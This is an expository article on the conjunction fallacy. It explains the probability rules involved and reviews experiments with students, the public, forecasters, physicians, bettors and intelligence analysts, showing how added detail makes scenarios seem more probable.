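# The conjunction fallacy and the persuasiveness of detailed future scenarios

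## What the conjunction rule says and how experiments test it

People often have to judge probabilities they cannot calculate, such as how likely a defendant is to be guilty, a candidate to win an election, or a patient to respond to treatment. One way to study such judgments is to compare them with the laws of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) built the best-known problem in this field around a fictitious woman named Linda.

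Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy. As a student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which of these statements about her is more probable?

- T: Linda is a bank teller.
- T and F: Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Most of the students who answered this question chose "T and F". That answer cannot be right, whatever Linda is like, because T is true whenever "T and F" is true. T would also be true if Linda were a bank teller with no interest in feminism.

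A conjunction is a statement that two or more things are all true, and each of those things is a constituent. Someone who judges a conjunction more probable than one of its constituents commits the conjunction fallacy. The mistake could matter beyond guesses about Linda, because business plans, prosecutors' accounts of crimes and forecasts of how a war will begin are also conjunctions, and they can have dozens of constituents. If adding detail makes such an account more convincing, people become more confident in it even though it has become less probable.

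### The rule and its proof

The conjunction rule is the inequality P(A and B) ≤ P(B). In words, the probability that A and B both happen is no greater than the probability that B happens. The same holds for A.

Counting makes the reason plain. Take 1,000 women who fit Linda's description, and suppose that 20 of them are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are somewhere among those 20. There may be 5 of them, or 19, or all 20, but there cannot be 21. In general, B can happen in two ways that never overlap, with A or without it, so

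P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A and B). The two are equal only when B has no chance of happening without A.

The proof makes no assumption about how A and B are related. Suppose each has a probability of 50%. The probability that both happen is then at most 50%. It is 50% if they always occur together, 25% if they are independent, meaning that learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, and zero if they never occur together.

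Experimenters can use the conjunction rule without knowing the true probability of any event. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities to a one-off event, so an experimenter usually has no correct answer against which to mark a single estimate. But the rule limits how two estimates can relate to each other, so a person who ranks "T and F" above T has made a mistake even though nobody knows how probable it is that Linda works in a bank. The rule also holds in several formal theories of belief that depart from the standard probability calculus, so adopting one of them would not excuse the answer.

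### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The conjunction rule sets a ceiling. To find the actual probability of a conjunction one needs the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The term P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. When the two events are independent, it equals P(B). Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, give the example of drawing one marble from each of two boxes, one with 50% black marbles and the other with 80%. The chance that both marbles are black is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%.

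The multiplication rule is stricter than the conjunction rule. An estimate of 45% for the chance of two black marbles violates the multiplication rule, which gives 40%, but satisfies the conjunction rule because 45% is below both 50% and 80%. Testing the multiplication rule also requires numerical estimates, whereas a ranking is enough to show a violation of the conjunction rule.

The probability of a longer chain of events is the product of each step's probability given all the steps before it. A scenario is an account of a possible future as a sequence of specified events. For example, a drought ruins a country's wheat harvest, its government bans grain exports, the price of bread doubles in a neighbouring country, crowds fill that country's capital, and its government falls. If each step has an 80% probability given the earlier ones, the joint probability is 64% after two steps, 51% after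 three and 41% after four. After all five it is about 33%, so the whole scenario will probably not happen even though each step is likely given the earlier ones.

People tend to miss this decline. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a betting experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel. Participants could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little, and they expect the same habit to make people too optimistic about plans, which succeed only if every step does.

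The 33% in the grain example is the probability of the whole story. The neighbouring government is more likely than that to fall, because governments also fall through coups, lost elections and scandals, none of which needs a drought. There is a 59% chance that the chain breaks somewhere in its first four steps. If the government still falls in a third of those cases, that adds about 20 percentage points, and the probability that it falls rises to about 52%. An outcome that many routes can produce is disjunctive (a disjunction is a statement that at least one of several things is true), and its probability is at least as high as that of its most likely route. Multiplying the steps of a scenario therefore gives the probability of only one route, and a reader who wants the probability of the outcome must also consider the others.

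### Direct, indirect and transparent tests

In the main version of the Linda experiment, participants ranked eight statements from most to least probable. The list contained T, F, "T and F" and five fillers, such as that Linda teaches in an elementary school or sells insurance. This is a direct test, because the same person judges both the conjunction and its constituents. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the term "conjunction fallacy" for violations in direct tests.

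In an indirect test, different people judge the two events. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group judged the probability of a California earthquake that would cause a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first event includes the second. This result is called a conjunction error. Many later authors use "error" and "fallacy" interchangeably, but the two findings support different conclusions. No student in the flood study gave contradictory answers, because each judged only one event. Someone in the first group who had thought of California might well have given a higher estimate. An indirect test therefore shows that the added detail raised a group's estimates, but not whether any one person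 would have kept both judgments after seeing them together.

Direct tests differ in how plainly they show the overlap between the statements. Tversky and Kahneman call a test subtle when participants can easily miss that one statement contains another, as they can in a list of eight. A transparent test makes the relation hard to miss, for example by offering only the two critical statements. A still more explicit version replaces T with the statement that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". People who break the rule in a subtle test may simply have overlooked the overlap, but that explanation is much weaker when the test is transparent.

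For some purposes, the indirect test is better than the transparent one. Tversky and Kahneman argue that it may give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning, because a physician, judge or political analyst usually concentrates on one event and has little occasion to compare it with a broader one. Someone who reads a detailed scenario is in much the same position as the students who read about the earthquake, since both see the conjunction without the bare outcome for comparison.

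### How often and by how much

Experimenters usually report the share of participants who broke the rule, which measures how common violations are but not how large they are. A participant who gives T a probability of 10% and "T and F" 11% counts the same as one who gives them 10% and 60%.

Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, measured the size of the error directly by asking for percentages and subtracting one estimate from the other. One problem, a companion to the Linda problem, described a man named Bill in terms that suit an accountant but not a jazz player. Among 100 adults recruited online, the average estimate for "accountant who plays jazz" exceeded the one for "plays jazz" by 6 to 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On a question about age and heart attacks, the interval was about 1 to 9 points. These averages include people who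 made no mistake, so the gap among those who did was larger. Even so, the averages are smaller than a headline error rate can suggest.

Most of the 1983 data are rankings or ratings, which can't be used to calculate how large a correction is needed, but one question asked for numerical estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter, so at least one of the figures is wrong, and reconciling them would require a correction by a factor of nearly three. Tversky and Kahneman also caution that they designed their problems to elicit violations of the rule. The rates they found therefore don't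 indicate how often people break it in ordinary life.

The violation rate can be high even when the gap between the conjunction and its constituent is small. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) note that violations range from 10% of answers or fewer to 80% or more, depending on the events. In their model, people reason according to probability theory but with random noise, and violations are most frequent when the values for the conjunction and the constituent are close, because a little noise is then enough to reverse their order.

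A judgment can also be far off without violating the conjunction rule. In the marble example, an estimate of 49% is nine points too high but respects the rule. An experimenter can measure this kind of error only by knowing the true probability, as Nilsson and colleagues did in one experiment. Their 29 students learned the contents of five boxes by watching repeated samples, then estimated the chance of particular pairs of draws. About half of these estimates violated the conjunction rule, and on average the estimates were 17 to 18 percentage points too high. No comparable figure exists for a scenario about next year's politics, because nobody knows its true probability.

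### Representativeness and the two kinds of added detail

Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result by representativeness, which is how well an outcome matches a mental picture of the person or process that would produce it. The picture may be of a woman, a coin or the world economy. An outcome can match because it resembles the picture, or because the person or process seems disposed to produce it. They proposed that people asked for a probability often assess this match and let it guide their answer.

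The shortcut often works, since common things also tend to be typical. But a narrow description can closely match the typical case and still cover very few people. In one group of Stanford undergraduates, 68% said it was more representative of a female student there to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh over 135. In a different group, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds.

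A conjunction can resemble a person more closely than one of its parts does. Feminism suits Linda and bank work does not, so adding feminism to the bank job makes the description fit her better. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. This ranking is sensible as a judgment of resemblance but becomes a fallacy when people give it as a judgment of probability.

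In Linda's case, the added detail of her feminism fits the personality described but does not explain why she would work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of the description by removing it and calling her only a "31-year-old woman". Almost everyone then obeyed the rule.

The 1983 paper also describes a different kind of problem, in which the added detail seems to cause or explain the outcome. Participants read that a health survey covered a representative sample of men in British Columbia, and that one of them, Mr. F., was picked at random. They were asked whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Participants knew almost nothing about Mr. F., so being over 55 did not fit him in particular, but it made a heart attack easier to understand. Of 115 students, 58% chose the conjunction.

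The experimenters tested whether the link between age and heart attacks was responsible for the violations by assigning the two facts to unrelated men. The conjunction now stated that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that Mr. G. was over 55. Each fact was as probable as before, but neither helped to explain the other, and the violation rate fell to 29%. The link therefore accounts for about half of the violations in the original version.

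Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable it is that both will happen. The first probability is usually higher, and it pulls up the estimate of the conjunction. The earthquake and the flood have this causal structure, as do the problems on which professional forecasters made the same error. Scenario writers also rely on cause and effect to make a sequence of events intelligible, and each cause they add is another event that has to happen.

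## Experiments with students and the general public

Tversky and Kahneman ran their main study on three groups of students with different levels of statistical training. The undergraduates, at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, had no background in probability or statistics. The second group, medical students and first-year graduate students in psychology and education, had taken at least one statistics course. The third group, doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory.

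Everyone took a direct test on either Linda or Bill by ranking all eight statements. They then took an indirect test on the other character, with a list that contained either the conjunction or its separate constituents. In the direct test on Linda, 89% of the undergraduates, 90% of the middle group and 85% of the doctoral students ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The figures for Bill, the accountant who plays jazz, were 92%, 86% and 83%. Overall, 88% of the rankings broke the rule, and training made no detectable difference. But only 32 doctoral students took the direct test on each character, so a modest benefit from training could have gone undetected.

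With 1 as the most probable, the undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, whether or not both statements were on the list. Tversky and Kahneman had expected the direct test to help, because anyone reading the full list would see "bank teller" twice, once alone and once with feminism added.

The probability rankings also closely followed the separate group's rankings by resemblance, with a correlation between average ranks of .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda, where 1 would be a perfect match. A high correlation doesn't by itself show an error, since Linda both resembles a feminist and probably is one. The rankings of the conjunction are more informative, because the two questions have different correct answers there, yet most people in both groups gave the same answer.

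### Making the overlap obvious

The next experiments removed the distracting statements. When 142 undergraduates had only "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to choose between, 85% chose the conjunction. Reversing the order of the options had no effect. Another 119 students rated both statements on a nine-point scale of likelihood, and 82% of them gave the conjunction the higher rating.

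Tversky and Kahneman then tested whether people would recognise the correct reasoning when they saw it. They showed 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The first was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller but some bank tellers are not feminists. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she seems more like a feminist activist than like someone who works in a bank. Most students (65%) found the second argument more convincing, although it is invalid. With only 58 students, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the result is better evidence that the valid argument failed to persuade many students than that a large majority would reject it.

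These students may have seen the overlap. In interviews after the transparent tests, participants generally said they had noticed that one statement included the other, but those without statistical training did not think this settled the question. Most did not defend their answers. One accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

When 88 Stanford students read a similar pair of arguments about sequences of die rolls, 76% picked the valid one. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because the die question let students reject both arguments. Even so, the contrast suggests that people who can follow the rule in a gambling problem may not apply it to a description of a person. Statistical training did reduce errors on a transparent version of the Linda problem, which suggests that training helps people apply the rule once they notice the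 overlap.

### Adding a cause or a motive

Tversky and Kahneman used the problems with a causal link to test a simpler explanation, that people estimate the probability of each constituent separately and then average the two. This would always place the conjunction above the less likely constituent. The heart-attack problem is evidence against averaging as a full explanation. Averaging would have produced as many violations when the facts were about two unrelated men as when they were about one, but the rate was half as high with two men. Averaging could still account for some of the remaining violations, since nothing connected the two men.

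A problem about a runner provides stronger evidence against averaging. Peter is a college student whose best time for the mile this season is 4 minutes 6 seconds. The participants, 96 Stanford undergraduates, ranked five possible results of his next race, including these three:

- He runs the second half-mile in under 1:55.
- He runs the mile in under 4 minutes.
- He runs the second half-mile in under 1:55 and completes the mile in under 4 minutes.

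Of the students, 76% ranked the conjunction above at least one of its constituents, and 48% ranked it above both. Averaging the probabilities of the two constituents would place the conjunction between them, so it cannot explain why nearly half the students ranked the conjunction above both. The link between the two events can explain this, because running a fast second half is a way of breaking four minutes. In a plainer case of inclusion, none of the same students ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06.

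The murder problem tested the effect of adding a motive. Students read about John P., a mild-mannered but somewhat secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation into him from most to least likely. One conclusion given to 86 students was that he had killed an employee. Another 85 students saw the same conclusion with a motive added, which was to prevent the employee from talking to the police. With the motive, the killing's average rank rose from 3.17 to 2.90, and the share of students who ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict rose from 23% to 50%. The version with the motive cannot be more likely, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

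This was an indirect test, so the result is a conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own and does not immediately come to mind. The last condition suggests that part of the error arises because students who read only that John P. had killed an employee rated this too low. They may have done so because they could not think of a reason for it. In that case, the motive would have corrected an underestimate as well as made the story more attractive.

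Extra detail can make a statement seem more probable only if the details are compatible with one another. Participants thought it likely that Bill was bored by music, but they judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part, as the conjunction rule requires. The details need not be causally linked. In a problem about a policeman prone to violence, adding a recent assault on a suspect fit his character but did not explain why he would deal drugs. Participants still ranked the allegation that he was in the heroin trade and had committed the assault above the allegation about heroin alone.

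### A test on the general public

The experiments above used students at two selective universities, who may not reason like other people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a much larger sample. It included the Linda problem in a long survey of 2,058 American adults, recruited online to represent the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Some participants rated how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, and others rated how probable it was that she was a feminist bank teller. The second group gave higher ratings on average, and did so again when participants answered the same version about three weeks later.

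So the Linda effect also occurs outside student samples and after the early 1980s. But this test was indirect, so it can't show how many American adults would break the conjunction rule if they saw both statements. Participants also answered on a six-point scale, and differences on that scale can't be converted exactly into percentage points of probability.

People's existing beliefs affect which details raise the error rate. In *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful*, participants in New Zealand committed the fallacy about a serial killer more often when the added detail described the killer as an atheist than when it described the killer as religious. Among participants given the atheist version, those who believed more strongly in God made the error more often.

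### Poker chips, personalities and thinking aloud

Problems about people mix probability with beliefs about personality. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared them with a game in which participants could work out the answer. A single player competes against a pair. Each player draws a chip from a bag, and the pair succeeds only if both members draw the winning colour. If both sides succeed or both fail, they draw again. One member of the pair always has the same mix of chips as the single player, so the pair's chance of success is the single player's chance multiplied by the other member's chance.

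Strictly speaking, neither outcome contains the other, because the players draw from different bags, but the game still tests whether people realise that needing a second success can only lower the odds. Adults rated each side's chance of winning from 0 to 100, and it counted as an error if they gave the pair the higher number. The table shows the share of psychology undergraduates who made the error in each of three studies, along with the chances for a single round of draws.

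| Single player's chance | Pair's chance | Study 1 (82 adults) | Study 2 (130 adults) | Study 3 (76 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 56% | 27% | 42% | 42% |
| 25% | 6% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 25% | 19% | 60% | 55% | 72% |

Errors were most common when the single player had a 25% chance and one member of the pair had a 75% chance. Marshall and Meins conclude that people are drawn to a high probability whether it belongs to the single player or to a member of the pair, and they regard this as a form of representativeness.

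The table also fits another explanation, Costello and Watts's noise model, in which random errors reverse the order of close values. The game with the most errors is the one in which the two sides are closest, at 25% and 19%. The two games with a gap of 19 points had similar error rates in every study, although one involved high chances and the other low ones. But errors that were equally likely in either direction could not push the error rate above 50%, and it reached 72% in the third study.

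Children aged 4 to 11 played an equivalent game with teddy bears and building bricks, and said which team would win. At every age, their answers did not differ significantly from guessing, whatever the mix of bricks. But age mattered on questions about other children's likes and habits. In the second study, after hearing a short story about each character, 4- and 5-year-olds made errors on 41% to 51% of the problems, 7- to 9-year-olds on 74% to 89%, and 10- and 11-year-olds on 76% to 94%. A child who rated the three statements at random on the eight-point scale would make an error about 60% of the time, so the older children were not just guessing. Children may learn which kinds of people tend to have which habits before they learn that an extra condition lowers the odds.

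If a single weakness in reasoning caused both kinds of error, people who made many mistakes about chips should also have made many about Linda, Bill and similar characters. The connection was slight among adults, with correlations of .24, .22 and .19 in the three studies, and the last was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of .24 means that performance on one task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The true connection could be stronger, because the tests had only three or four problems of each kind and short tests measure individual differences poorly. The correlation was .45 among the 10- and 11-year-olds, but there were only 33 of them. Marshall and Meins found no reliable connection among younger children.

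In the third study, the 76 undergraduates first answered both kinds of problem silently and then answered another set while thinking aloud, which was meant to slow them down and make them rely less on a quick impression. The average number of errors fell from 2.11 to 1.82 on the three problems about people and from 1.87 to 1.72 on the four chip games. The drop on the chip games was small enough to be due to chance.

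The improvement on the problems about people is weak evidence that slower thinking helps. Everyone did the silent round first, so practice could have caused the improvement. The spoken round also used different characters and stories. Error rates on two of its three problems were 65% and 68%, close to the silent round's 67% to 74%. Most of the improvement came from the third problem, which had an error rate of 49% and may have been easier.

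### What the error rates can measure

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed their 1983 problems to produce errors, and error rates vary widely even on the same problem. On the Linda problem, 37% of the adults in Marshall and Meins's first study committed the fallacy, compared with 45% in the second and 67% in the third. All were psychology undergraduates at the same university, and the researchers could not explain the difference. In Yechiam and Zeif's 2023 meta-analysis, *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, participants without a financial incentive answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Their error rate was therefore about 55%, compared with 88% in the original study, but researchers had chosen these problems, too, because they expected mistakes.

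Tversky and Kahneman argued that the underlying bias might be more common than violations of the conjunction rule. They thought people generally overestimate the probability of outcomes that fit their mental picture and underestimate the probability of those that do not, but that this pushes a conjunction above its constituent only in extreme cases. This is plausible, but establishing it requires people's actual estimates rather than a count of violations, and researchers have seldom published those estimates in full. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, went through 4,080 articles that cited Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper up to 2016. Of the 272 that had experiments on probability estimates, only 37 reported figures for both constituents and the conjunction. Many of the others gave just the percentage of people who committed the fallacy.

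Those 37 articles yielded 416 sets of estimates, and almost none involved events that people considered less than 10% likely. Only two sets had both constituents at 50% or below and the conjunction above 50%. Veloz and Sobetska could not tell whether such cases are rare or researchers have not looked for them. The shortage of data on unlikely events matters for detailed scenarios, because a story with many uncertain steps will often have a probability well below 10%.

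## Experiments with forecasters, physicians and other experts

Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters, among others, about very unlikely events. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983. An invasion was plausible because Poland had been under martial law since December 1981. Both groups answered on a nine-category scale: less than 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more.

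The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. A geometric mean limits the influence of a few high answers. For 0.1% and 10%, for example, it is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%.

The forecasters also judged the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Three months earlier, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had used the same scale to answer several questions about 1983, including the one about the flood and the California earthquake.

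| Participants | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In each case the group that read about a cause gave higher estimates, and the difference was statistically significant. Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, but the increase was only a third of a percentage point, somewhat less than the gap between neighbouring categories on the scale. The table can't show whether forecasters are more prone to the error than students, because the two populations answered different questions.

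The Soviet Union did not invade Poland in 1983 and the superpowers did not break off relations. That outcome was likely whether the chance was one in 700 or one in 200, so it does not show which group of forecasters was closer to the truth.

### Did the added cause only remind people?

Perhaps the first group of forecasters overlooked Poland and would have raised their estimates if someone had mentioned it. The students who judged the flood may likewise have overlooked California, and Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a "reminder" of how a disastrous flood could happen. On this account, the first group's error was to estimate the probability of the suspension too low.

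The oil question partly supports this explanation. The added cause had a smaller effect there, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. Mentioning the price rise would then add little. But the comparison is weak evidence because the two questions differ in many other ways, and even the obvious cause raised the average by about 60%.

Reyna and Adam (2003), in *Fuzzy‐Trace Theory, Risk Communication, and Product Labeling in Sexually Transmitted Diseases*, consider a similar problem among health professionals and attribute it to a failure of retrieval. Someone who knows the risks of particular infections may not recall them when the question does not name those infections, and so may underestimate the overall risk.

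The reminder account explains how the forecasters could have gone wrong, but it doesn't justify their estimates. The probability of a suspension includes suspensions that follow an invasion of Poland, a war in the Middle East, a spy scandal, or something nobody at the congress had thought of. A forecaster who can't list every cause should allow for those missing from the list. If the estimate rises when someone names a missing cause, the forecaster had not allowed enough for such causes.

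Tversky and Kahneman concede that even a sophisticated judge would find it very hard to ensure that no narrower version of an event seems more probable than the event itself. A judge could guarantee consistency by dividing every event into elementary possibilities and adding up their probabilities, but this is not feasible for most practical questions.

The Istanbul study shows that adding a plausible cause can raise professional forecasters' estimates when it should lower them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least one of the averages must be wrong. The estimate for the bare outcome may have been too low, the estimate for the detailed version too high, or both, and the data cannot show which. A detailed scenario may correct an oversight if people underestimate the bare outcome, but it misleads them if they overestimate the detailed version. Only a direct test can show whether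 individual experts contradict themselves.

### Physicians

Tversky and Kahneman gave such a test to 103 internists, specialists in adult medicine. Thirty-seven came from the Boston area and were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard, and 66 had admitting privileges at the New England Medical Center.

One of the five problems concerned a 55-year-old woman who had a blood clot in the lung ten days after surgery to remove her gallbladder. The physicians ranked six possibilities by how likely they were to be among the conditions she experienced. One was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with a lung clot. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. The others included calf pain and coughing up blood.

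Each physician first answered two or three problems that listed either the unusual symptom or the combination, but not both. The remaining problems listed both. On these direct tests, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination above the unusual symptom, with a range of 73% to 100% across the five problems. Seeing both possibilities did not correct the error. With 1 as the most likely, the average ranks were 2.7 for the combination and 4.6 for the unusual symptom, compared with 2.8 and 4.3 when a physician saw only one of them.

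A physician might have taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and no other symptom, in which case the combination could be more likely. To prevent this, the instructions stated that the patient could experience more than one of the conditions. At the end, Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood a single symptom, and 60 said they had taken it to be among the patient's symptoms, not the only one. These answers rely on the physicians' memory of how they had read the lists, but nearly all of them agreed, so misreading is unlikely to explain a 91% error rate.

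The physicians' medical knowledge seems to have shaped their answers but not prevented the conjunction fallacy. A separate group of 32 physicians at Stanford ranked the symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition, and these rankings correlated above .95 with the probability rankings on all five problems. Another 24 physicians, mostly residents at Stanford Hospital, discussed their own answers to the questionnaire as a group. They did not defend their errors, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

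That reaction suggests that many would have avoided the mistake if they had noticed the overlap. Listing six possibilities made the overlap harder to notice, and the experiment had no version with only the two critical statements. Tversky and Kahneman also had medical consultants choose a symptom that did not fit each case. The 91% is therefore evidence that clinical expertise does not prevent the error on such problems, but it is a poor estimate of how often physicians make it at work.

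Little medical evidence followed for decades. Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018), in *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians’ Probability Judgment*, looked through more than 100 studies of the fallacy and found only one other problem with medical content. In it, about half of a group of medical students early in their training thought that a patient with a common cold was more likely to have a runny nose and diarrhoea than to have diarrhoea.

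In their own experiment, Crupi and colleagues looked for a more extreme error, the double fallacy, in which a physician judges a combination more likely than either of its parts. Nearly half of the students made this error in the problem about Peter the runner. Physicians made it too, both when diagnosing patients and when predicting what would happen to them. Simple averaging cannot explain this result either.

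They propose that physicians rely on evidential impact, which is how much one fact raises or lowers the probability of another. A test result that raises the chance of a disease from 1% to 10% has a large impact, but the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. If a clinical sign and a diagnosis strongly support each other, a physician may mistake the strength of that support for the probability that both are present.

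Treatment often depends on several steps that must all succeed, and physicians' numerical estimates are more informative than rankings in such cases. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, examined how well physicians judge the overall chance of success in a sequence of independent events. According to Discover's *What happens when medical physicians miscalculate probabilities*, 215 physicians estimated the probability for two procedures combined and then for each one separately. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Physicians overestimating treatment success could create risks for patients* reports that their combined estimates were consistently higher than the product of their separate estimates.

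Both outlets call this the conjunction fallacy, but the comparison tests the stricter multiplication rule, so a physician's estimate can be too high without breaking the conjunction rule. Such an overestimate still matters to a patient deciding whether to accept the risks of a procedure.

### Football bettors

Sports give researchers many predictions whose outcomes become known within days, which the Istanbul questions did not. People still commit the conjunction fallacy when predicting sports, even though everyone recognises that chance affects the results. In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people in Oregon to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

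These people had no special knowledge of tennis, but researchers later studied people who bet on football. Nilsson and Andersson (2010) asked participants about the results of single matches and about combinations of results. *Overconfidence bias and conjunction fallacy in predicting outcomes of football matches* (Erceg and Galic, 2013) reports that participants judged an unlikely or moderately likely result more probable when it was combined with one or two very likely ones. For example, adding an expected Liverpool win over Wigan could make a bet on Stoke City to beat Manchester United look better, although the bet then required both results. Adding a second unlikely result did not have this effect. The sample was small, and its members bet only 1.8 times a month on average, so the experiment could not show how more betting experience affects these judgments.

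Erceg and Galic compared 67 men who bet frequently with 63 who had never bet or bet at most a few times a year. Most of the frequent bettors bet at least several times a week, and 93% rated their knowledge of European football as good or excellent, compared with 32% of the others. They recruited both groups through friends and acquaintances.

The participants first judged 74 single results from eight European leagues, such as a home win for Everton against Arsenal, before the matches took place. They then judged 40 pairs made from those results. Based on an online bookmaker's odds, 30 pairs combined a likely result with an unlikely one, and 10 combined two likely results. Half of the participants said whether each bet would win and how confident they were. The other half said how many times out of 100 it would win. Giving a pair a better chance than one of its parts counted as a violation.

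| | Frequent bettors | Sporadic bettors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, confidence questions | 49% | 43% |
| Violations, "out of 100" questions | 53% | 36% |
| Correct predictions, confidence questions | 57% | 53% |
| Correct predictions, "out of 100" questions | 65% | 63% |

The frequent bettors predicted more accurately but broke the conjunction rule more often. Both differences were statistically significant overall, and adjusting for age and education did not change the conclusions. The form of the question had no reliable effect on violations.

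The bettors' advantage in accuracy was modest. Erceg and Galic had randomly assigned each match a home win, draw or away win, in proportion to how often such results occur. About 63% of the single bets could therefore be expected to lose, so a person who knew nothing about football could have done about as well as the best group by answering "no" every time.

The violation rates also call for caution. Participants had no money at stake, and they judged all the single matches before the pairs and could not go back, so some may have forgotten their earlier answers. But both groups faced these conditions, so the procedure alone does not easily explain the frequent bettors' higher rate. Erceg and Galic had predicted this difference from research on gamblers, who often overrate their own skill and treat losses as near misses. People who already hold such beliefs may be more likely to take up betting,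 in which case experience did not cause the errors.

### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts regularly compare explanations and estimate probabilities in their work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British analysts a problem about a prisoner from an imaginary region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts knew what share of the population belonged to each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of the 12 the prisoner had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe, that he was friendly and that he was hostile.

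He had to belong to exactly one of the four tribes, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. In the group that was free to use any method, they added up to 154% on average. The probabilities of "friendly" and "hostile" added up to 98%, close to the correct total. The analysts had therefore assigned 56 percentage points more to the four tribes than to "friendly" and "hostile", although the two sets of categories covered exactly the same people.

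An analyst can give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the whole without committing the conjunction fallacy. Suppose she gives the two hostile tribes probabilities of 35% and 50%, and gives "hostile" 60%. Neither tribe's probability is higher than that of the category, but their sum exceeds it by 25 points. The experiment tested support theory's prediction about whether the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole. Support theory is a psychological account of how an event's description affects its judged probability.

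The result is nevertheless relevant to the reminder explanation of the Istanbul study. All six questions were on the same page, and the ones about the tribes came first, so the analysts had just considered both ways the prisoner could be hostile when they judged whether he was. They still gave the general category a lower probability than its parts, so failing to think of the parts cannot fully explain their answers.

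Half of the analysts had just learned a standard intelligence technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and had to use it on this problem. It involves listing hypotheses and evidence in a table, scoring how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. These analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177%, which is worse than the other group's 154%, although the difference could be due to chance. The technique helped them recognise which evidence was useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of .68 with a mathematical measure, compared with .17 in the other group.

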